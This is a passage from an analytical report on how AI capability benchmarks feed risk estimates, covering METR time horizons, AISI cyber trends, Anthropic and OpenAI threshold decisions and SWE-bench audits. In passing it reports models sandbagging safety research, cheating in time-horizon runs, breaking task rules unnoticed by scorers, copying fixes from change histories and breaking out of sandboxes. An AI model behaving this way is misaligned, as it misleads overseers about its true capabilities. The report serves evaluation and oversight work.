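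METR also used the January suite to re-estimate 14 models it had already measured, and their values changed. GPT-5 went from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, a 56% increase. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), to 5 hours 20 minutes, an increase of only 10%. Because the increases differed, the owner of a table could not have corrected for the new suite by multiplying every row by the same number.

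Suppose that in 2025 experts had filled in a table of harm probabilities for models with horizons of two, four and eight hours. GPT-5's measured horizon was just above two hours in December and not far below four hours in February, although the model was the same. Users could not have seen this change from the table.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). The penalty affects the fit most where there are few tasks, which may be why the horizons of recent models changed more.

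Some uncertainty also comes from the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data because the original method treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The author is pseudonymous and had AI write nearly all the code, so the exact figures need independent checking.

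The same reanalysis found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. This helps anyone estimating how fast AI is improving, but not the user of a score-to-harm table, who has to find the row for one particular model. On the invented curve, a factor of 2.3 changes the estimate by 6 percentage points.

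### The UK institute's cyber horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to a separate, narrower set of cybersecurity tasks, which are closer than METR's to the attacks in SaferAI's risk models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

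These revisions affect how long a table stays useful. If leading models are three doublings below the top row, they reach it in 24 months at the November rate and in about 14 months at the February rate. An owner who used the November estimate to schedule a review for the end of 2027 would be almost a year late if the February estimate were right.

AISI's hours are also not interchangeable with METR's. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February estimate uses 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A criminal group willing to pay for more computing might get further than the measured horizon. METR also finds different horizons in different fields, so an eight-hour result on AISI's suite can't go directly into an eight-hour row based on METR's. Joining the two scales would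 take evidence about how the same models do on both.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR released new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations relevant to the automation of AI research, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR has added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

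The new tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but it is less certain how long these tasks would take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Faisal also notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. It is expensive to pay several skilled people to spend weeks on one task, and some of them will fail to complete it.

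The open-ended tasks give some evidence about abilities that the older suite left out. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

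An expert who hears "a model that can do a week's work" may picture a week in an office, but METR's hours are those of a capable newcomer on a self-contained task, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were between 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Naam did not compare direct METR measurements of the same models, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but the gap is still very large for a table whose rows are given in hours.

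Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that seem especially relevant to cyberattacks. None of the tasks involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. An intruder in a company's network has defenders to deal with, and one careless step may end the attack. Experts can lower their estimates to account for these differences, but only if whoever runs the elicitation tells them what the hours refer to.

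### What a row in hours would have to state

A row labelled "8 hours" is too vague. A more usable label would be "a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, with the March 2026 correction, counting runs with detected cheating as failures". The row's owner could then use only values that METR had calculated this way, and would know to stop when METR changed its suite or rules.

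SaferAI asked its experts to imagine a model that solves the given task more than nine times in ten. On the curve from the start of this section, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours reaches 90% only on tasks of about 27 minutes. If the owner of a SaferAI-style table looked up that model in the four-hour row, they would assume it reliably solves tasks that it fails half the time.

For the cheating rule, it would help to ask experts for estimates under the standard count and have testers report the other counts beside it. If the counts differ as much as they did for Sol, the owner can't use a single row and should give a range. The top row's label should also include the limit of reliable measurement, which is 16 hours for the January suite. Experts would then estimate the harm for all models beyond that limit and have to say how far beyond it they expect those models to be.

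## Rule-out tests at Anthropic and OpenAI: what remains once a model exceeds them

A score-to-harm table needs a probability for every score. A company deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards often needs less information, because it mainly wants to know whether the model could help with the harmful act at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have used rule-out tests for this. A rule-out test is much easier than the harmful act, so if a model fails it, testers can assume the model lacks the dangerous capability.

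The company sets a score in advance, called the line, and a model either exceeds it or falls short. "Passing" would be confusing here because a high score is the unwelcome result.

Suppose the concern is that a model could guide an untrained person through months of laboratory work towards a biological weapon, and the test is to find the mistakes in a written laboratory procedure. A model that can't find them would be a poor guide, but one that finds them all might still be no help when an experiment goes wrong for a reason that isn't covered in the procedure.

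### The arithmetic of a one-sided test

Bayes' rule shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a developer gives a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing it, and 98% of dangerous models would exceed the line. If 30% of harmless models exceed it too, then

P(dangerous | exceeds) = (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 27%

P(dangerous | falls short) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 0.3%

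A score below the threshold divides the chance that a model is dangerous by about thirty, while a score above it multiplies that chance by less than three. As models improve in general, more harmless models also score above the threshold.

| Harmless models that exceed the line | Chance of danger if the model exceeds it | Chance of danger if it falls short | Share of all models that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
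| 30% | 27% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 60% | 15% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 95% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 5% |

In the last row, exceeding the line raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.3%. Falling short is also less reassuring than before, because only 5% of harmless models now do so, compared with 2% of dangerous ones, and a low score may just reflect a badly run test. A low score is also informative only if the model was trying. Testers can't assume that it was, because the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, relays a finding that one leading model underperforms on safety research tasks.

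The example keeps the starting chance at 10% to isolate the effect of the test. In practice that chance also rises as models improve, and a test that nearly every model exceeds doesn't help estimate by how much. Cybench's top row has the same problem, but models reach the line of a rule-out test sooner because developers deliberately set it low.

Showing that a model is dangerous, rather than ruling danger out, takes a test about as hard as the feared act. If 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones exceed the threshold on such a test, exceeding it raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 57%. These tests are expensive, and some would be reckless to run in full. Many models therefore exceed the thresholds on the easier tests although no one has shown that they can carry out the feared act. Most of the decisions described below concern such models.

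### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 makes it harder to steal the model or use it for catastrophic harm. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started preparing these safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them.

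Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not confirmed this. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's policy allowed it to "deploy a model under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". Anthropic planned to keep testing and said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It ruled out the need for the next tier, ASL-4.

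A precaution of this kind doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $50 million of expected damage if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger is above 2%. For every model that exceeds the line in the table above, that chance is over 2%, whether it is 27% or 10.3%, so the decision is the same. A company that adopts safeguards for all of these models can tolerate a saturated test, though it will pay for some safeguards it didn't need. Saturation is a bigger problem for someone who maintains a risk model, because 27% and 10.3% lead to very different estimates of damage.

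### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey of sixteen employees

By February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an ASL-4 threshold. One such threshold, for autonomy, was whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The fear is that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up so much that no one can keep it safe.

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that most of its automated evaluations "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy", a sentence reproduced in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026). On one automated test, which measures how much faster a model can make a program run, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, compares this with the test's 100-fold threshold and with a 300-fold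 mark that Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work.

For Opus 4.6, a staff survey replaced the automated tests as Anthropic's main evidence. The card for Opus 4.5, three months earlier, had listed such a survey beside the tests. Sixteen employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this evidence, including some non-public material. The lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five of the sixteen initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become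 more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as defined. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with employees who had given low answers.

In the key table of the survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", staff were asked which capabilities they didn't expect to see. METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because software developers in its earlier trials had misjudged it.

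The value of a survey like this depends on how often staff would give the same reassuring answers about a model that had reached the threshold, which nobody has measured. Suppose they would do so for 30% of such models and for 90% of models below the threshold. The survey would then lower a 10% starting probability that a model has reached the threshold to 3.6%. That is useful, but it is still more than ten times the 0.3% for a model that scored below the rule-out line when the test was new.

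METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Months of public use provide good evidence, but only after the developer has decided to release the model.

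The threshold itself also had a gap, because AI progress might speed up enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher. As METR pointed out, a model could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction.

### What version 3 of the policy changed

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, a few weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. Under the earlier versions, if Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, the model needed the next tier of safeguards.

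Version 3 keeps capability thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a set of independent notes on a later system card, it puts less weight on ruling them in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. When it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it has to discuss how the new model affects the last report.

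The consequ
ence of losing a rule-out also changed. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic said that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, its future reports would have to be more comprehensive. Version 3 of the policy also dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

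There is a reasonable case for replacing fixed thresholds with an overall assessment. Once nearly every model exceeds a test, a rule triggered by that test applies to nearly every model, and the company will be tempted to argue its way around the rule. An overall assessment can draw on weak evidence from many sources. But it makes it harder for outsiders to tell beforehand which result would change the decision, and the main attraction of a fixed threshold was that they could.

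Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version. Anthropic cited the model's "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for not making it generally available, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Here, judgement led to a more cautious decision than a threshold on a saturated test such as Cybench could have justified, so relying on judgement doesn't always favour release.

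### Biology and cybersecurity: expert exercises in place of a line

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

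Its evidence came partly from an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific projects. Such exercises combine expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, with an uplift trial, which estimates how much the model adds to what people could do without it. Related laboratory trials study novices instead of experts. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the main results from the system card.

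One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involved rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

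A risk modeller can learn more from this exercise than from an automated test, because it involves people with relevant skills and shows where the model's help breaks down. But the participants' answers and the graders' 15 days are both estimates of work that nobody did. The exercise also has no obvious threshold. The saving rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, and Mowshowitz, who agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, asks what higher number would have led Anthropic to decide that it had.

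He asks the same about cybersecurity. Anthropic's second cybersecurity tier is for a model that can carry out complete operations on its own, develop new means of attack and adapt to stay inside a target's systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is below that tier. One of the company's tests, ExploitBench, is close to saturation. On another, ExploitGym, the model solved 341 of 869 tasks, some of which can't be solved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

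These tests still distinguish between models, except perhaps ExploitBench. But they can't serve as rule-out tests, because none is both much easier than the feared act and hard enough that a current model falls short.

### Measuring the speed of research directly

For automated research, Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing the tests it can no longer use. Its policy now gives two ways a model can reach the threshold, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article co-written with a bot, quotes them at length. One is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 isn't close to this.

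The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that two years of improvement happen in one. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. This criterion addresses the gap that METR found in the Opus 4.6 assessment, because AI can double the pace without fully replacing anyone.

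Analysts measure the pace of progress by placing successive models on an index that combines many benchmarks and comparing how fast the index rises before and after a chosen date. If it rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, the acceleration factor would be 1.9. This factor doesn't measure the productivity of individual researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR considered this very weak evidence.

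METR made its own measurement between August and October, using internal data and interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the pace was nearly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. METR stressed that both figures are very uncertain.

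Anthropic had published several estimates of its own by then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives the one from the Opus 5.5 card.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Below 2; METR calculated 1.97 from the private version |
| Claude Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 |
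| METR, November, on Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 card, November | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |

The estimates cover different models and data, so they don't form a trend. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 partly because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Still, every central estimate in the table is below 2, although both intervals include 2.

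Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz objects that 32 of the 100 refits of the trend gave a factor of 2 or more. Even if this share is only a rough guide to the probability, a one-in-three chance of being over the threshold is much too high to rule out. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Cotra, of METR, read the November report as showing that Anthropic had now crossed it.

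The measured pace of AI progress has no ceiling, and it is much closer than a coding test to what people fear, but the measurement comes late. When a benchmark trend turns upwards, the research that produced the new models is already finished. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

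Because of the delay, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. On 10 November, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, the company said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. As Zinner points out, this is consistent with the card, which concerned a single model. But Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them. In this area, Anthropic once relied on tests with fixed lines, but it now uses an unpublished forecast to determine that a threshold has been met.

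### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels that call for safeguards, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, the 2025 version reserved Critical for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied safeguards before establishing that a model needed them. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it met the definition. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to its system card.

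On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. A wider release with restrictions began two days later.

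These announcements are three kinds of evidence. "Treated as High" describes a decision about safeguards and is consistent with almost any probability high enough to make safeguards worthwhile. "Cannot rule out Critical" means that the developer no longer has a convincing rule-out. A developer that names a model Critical claims that it has the capability, and by the arithmetic above, supporting that claim would take something like the second, harder kind of test. The seven months between OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity and its first Critical one therefore don't measure how fast cyber skill grew, because OpenAI gave the High rating as a precaution and the Critical rating because it found the capability.

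### Judgement, money and outside review

Mowshowitz argues that these determinations have come to depend on "vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data, he says, the numbers go up a little, and someone decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks most of the decisions have been good. On his blog thezvi, he supported releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but warned that the process behind the release was breaking down. He noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of the model for only three working days.

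He worries that the argument in each newer system card is based on a comparison with the previous model. If Anthropic asks only whether a model is moderately better than its predecessor, the answer may be reassuring every time, even as the total change becomes very large. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because every model is compared with the same score.

Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to decide that a new model is safe enough to sell. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company offered shares on 10 November at $70 to $78 each, which would value it at about $1.02 trillion at the top of the range. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes the central business plan as having AI improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

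It is harder to show that money changed any particular decision. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to keep it below the threshold. His reason is that METR had tested a stronger earlier version. This explanation is a guess, and developers change models before release for many reasons. Anthropic also had incentives to disclose that it had met the threshold. It did so in a document for investors, where omitting an important risk can lead to lawsuits and faster research is a selling point.

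Anthropic's response is partly precautionary. When it couldn't tell whether Opus 4 was dangerous, it protected the model as if it were. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company now also sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards also block most biology research tasks and legitimate security work such as penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their own systems.

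Safeguards such as ASL-3 work well against misuse, where the developer can restrict who gets the capability. They work less well for automated research, because the main user is Anthropic itself. Its plans for the automated research threshold include recording all critical AI development and using AI to watch for worrying behaviour by staff and models. These measures might catch a problem, but they don't limit the pace of research the way ASL-3 limits access to dangerous help.

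The second part is wider reporting with outside review. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had much deeper access than three days with an early model, and used it to publish disagreements with Anthropic, including the view that the public August report understated the acceleration.

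Other readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk. The argument has some force, but without that evidence, an outside risk modeller who wants a probability for the automated-research threshold has to start from METR's conclusions. METR's own researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence behind those conclusions.

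## SWE-bench: scores that rose faster than the skill they measured

One of Anthropic's tests for autonomy came from SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs. Most developers have reported their SWE-bench scores when releasing a model. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the main version because some of the answers were in models' training data and many of the tests were faulty.

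Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. Those in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch broke nothing else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

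The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, and SWE-bench reuses them to judge models' fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of the problem this causes. An issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

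To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped the 68.3% in which at least one of them found a serious problem. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers thought 196 of the 500 would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour.

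### Use as evidence of dangerous autonomy

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified partly for its Preparedness Framework. In 2024 it used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to decide whether a model had reached the Medium level of autonomy risk.

Anthropic tested models on the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks. Its policy had a "checkpoint" for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. By the time a model reached that checkpoint, the company aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, and to understand better how more capable models could cause harm. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the test's threshold was an average score above 50% over ten trials. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 tasks, or 47%, just below the threshold. The test was still in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had already applied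 ASL-3 to Opus 4 by the time it tested Opus 4.5, so the result probably changed little.

### From under 2% to 94%

| Date | Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Best model | Original SWE-bench | under 2% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Original SWE-bench | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best model | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best model | Verified | 80.9% |
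| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |

The same GPT-4o model scored twice as high on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's cleaned-up version of the benchmark, as on the original. Part of the increase could have come from a larger share of easy tasks in Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. A table that converted scores on the original version to harm probabilities would have needed new rows for Verified.

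Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed at around 80%. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine scores that Anthropic reported up to February 2026. Early gains from one score to the next were 9 to 16 points, and later ones were 0.5 to 3.7. According to Morph's *Claude benchmarks*, models from five other developers were within half a point of each other in September, at about 80.4%, while the leaders scored 85% to 95%.

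### The audit of February 2026

The slowdown made OpenAI ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

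In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue doesn't mention. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three faults that the developers had fixed together. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

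The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often fail. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning that a model's training data contained the tasks or their answers. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit details that could only have come from training. The tested models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A separate judging model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when GPT-5 had supplied only the task's ID.

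These results prove exposure, but a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. The best evidence that exposure raised scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning named this parameter and placed it in roughly the right software version. Without those 31 tasks, GPT-5.2's score would have been 6.2 points lower. OpenAI didn't estimate the total inflation for any model.

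### When a score is too high to be honest

Tests that reject correct patches lower the highest score a model can reach without leaked answers or loopholes. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, that maximum on Verified would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A higher score would be a reason to look for leaks or loopholes.

Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, so it must have passed the tests on at least about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered what those tests required. But OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a stronger model might guess more of the names that a project's developers would choose. If Epoch AI's estimate of a ceiling between 90% and 95% is right, the score is much less suspicious.

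Flawed tests can also make a rule-out test falsely reassuring. Suppose that 59.4% of Anthropic's 45 hard tasks were broken, the same share as in OpenAI's audit. A model could then legitimately solve at most 18 of them, or 40%, which is below the 50% line however skilled the model is. Opus 4.5 solved 21, so either fewer of these tasks are broken or the model got past some of the broken tests. Contamination has the opposite effect, pushing models over the line too early.

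An uncertain ceiling is especially damaging to any formula that converts scores into something else. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for converting Verified scores into time horizons. The estimated 50% horizon was 6 hours for Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The commenter had never published the method because, without knowing the score at which Verified saturates, "the derived time horizons could really be anything". The invented curve used for METR's horizons adds 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success each time the horizon doubles, so this difference would add about 13 points.

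### The replacement had the same faults

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a version with longer and more realistic tasks. When OpenAI tested for contamination, it had found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited Pro too.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In July OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

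Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so a patch can pass without doing everything the issue asks for. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the engineers' most common complaint. Such tests raise scores, so only the other faults lower the highest score a model can honestly reach, which is about 75% by the engineers' count. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable, for a ceiling between 76% and 85%.

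Claude Opus 4.8 scored above that whole range, reaching 87.1% on Pro at its maximum setting in a June study by Cursor, which makes coding tools. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's change history or the public web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%, below all these ceilings. These figures come second-hand from a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), but they fit with The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, which reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from change histories.

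The share of copied answers greatly overstates how much copying inflated the score. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the 87.1% score, but it fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked retrieval. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

### How testers can tell the defects apart

| Defect | Effect on the score | How testers can detect it |
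|---|---|---|
| Training on test material | Raises it | Ask the model to recall fixes; compare its patches with the originals; use new or altered tasks |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Lowers it, and the ceiling | Have engineers examine tasks that strong models keep failing |
| Tests that accept wrong answers | Raises it | Have engineers examine patches that passed |
| Tuning to the format | Raises it | Test the same skill in a different format |
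| Exploiting the scorer or the set-up | Raises it | Read records of the runs; close the loophole and test again |

Tuning to the format, an example of Goodhart's law, is the hardest of these to isolate because some of the resulting gain reflects real ability. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, another subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around the model. An attacker can use better software too, so a risk estimate should include that part of the gain but exclude any part that works only on tidy issues with automated tests.

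Testers can also cause the exploitation themselves. In two variants of a code-optimisation test, Anthropic repeatedly asked the model whether it could do more. This often led models to break the task's rules in ways the scorer didn't catch, so Anthropic stopped relying on those variants. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's time-horizon runs belongs in the same row of the table.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

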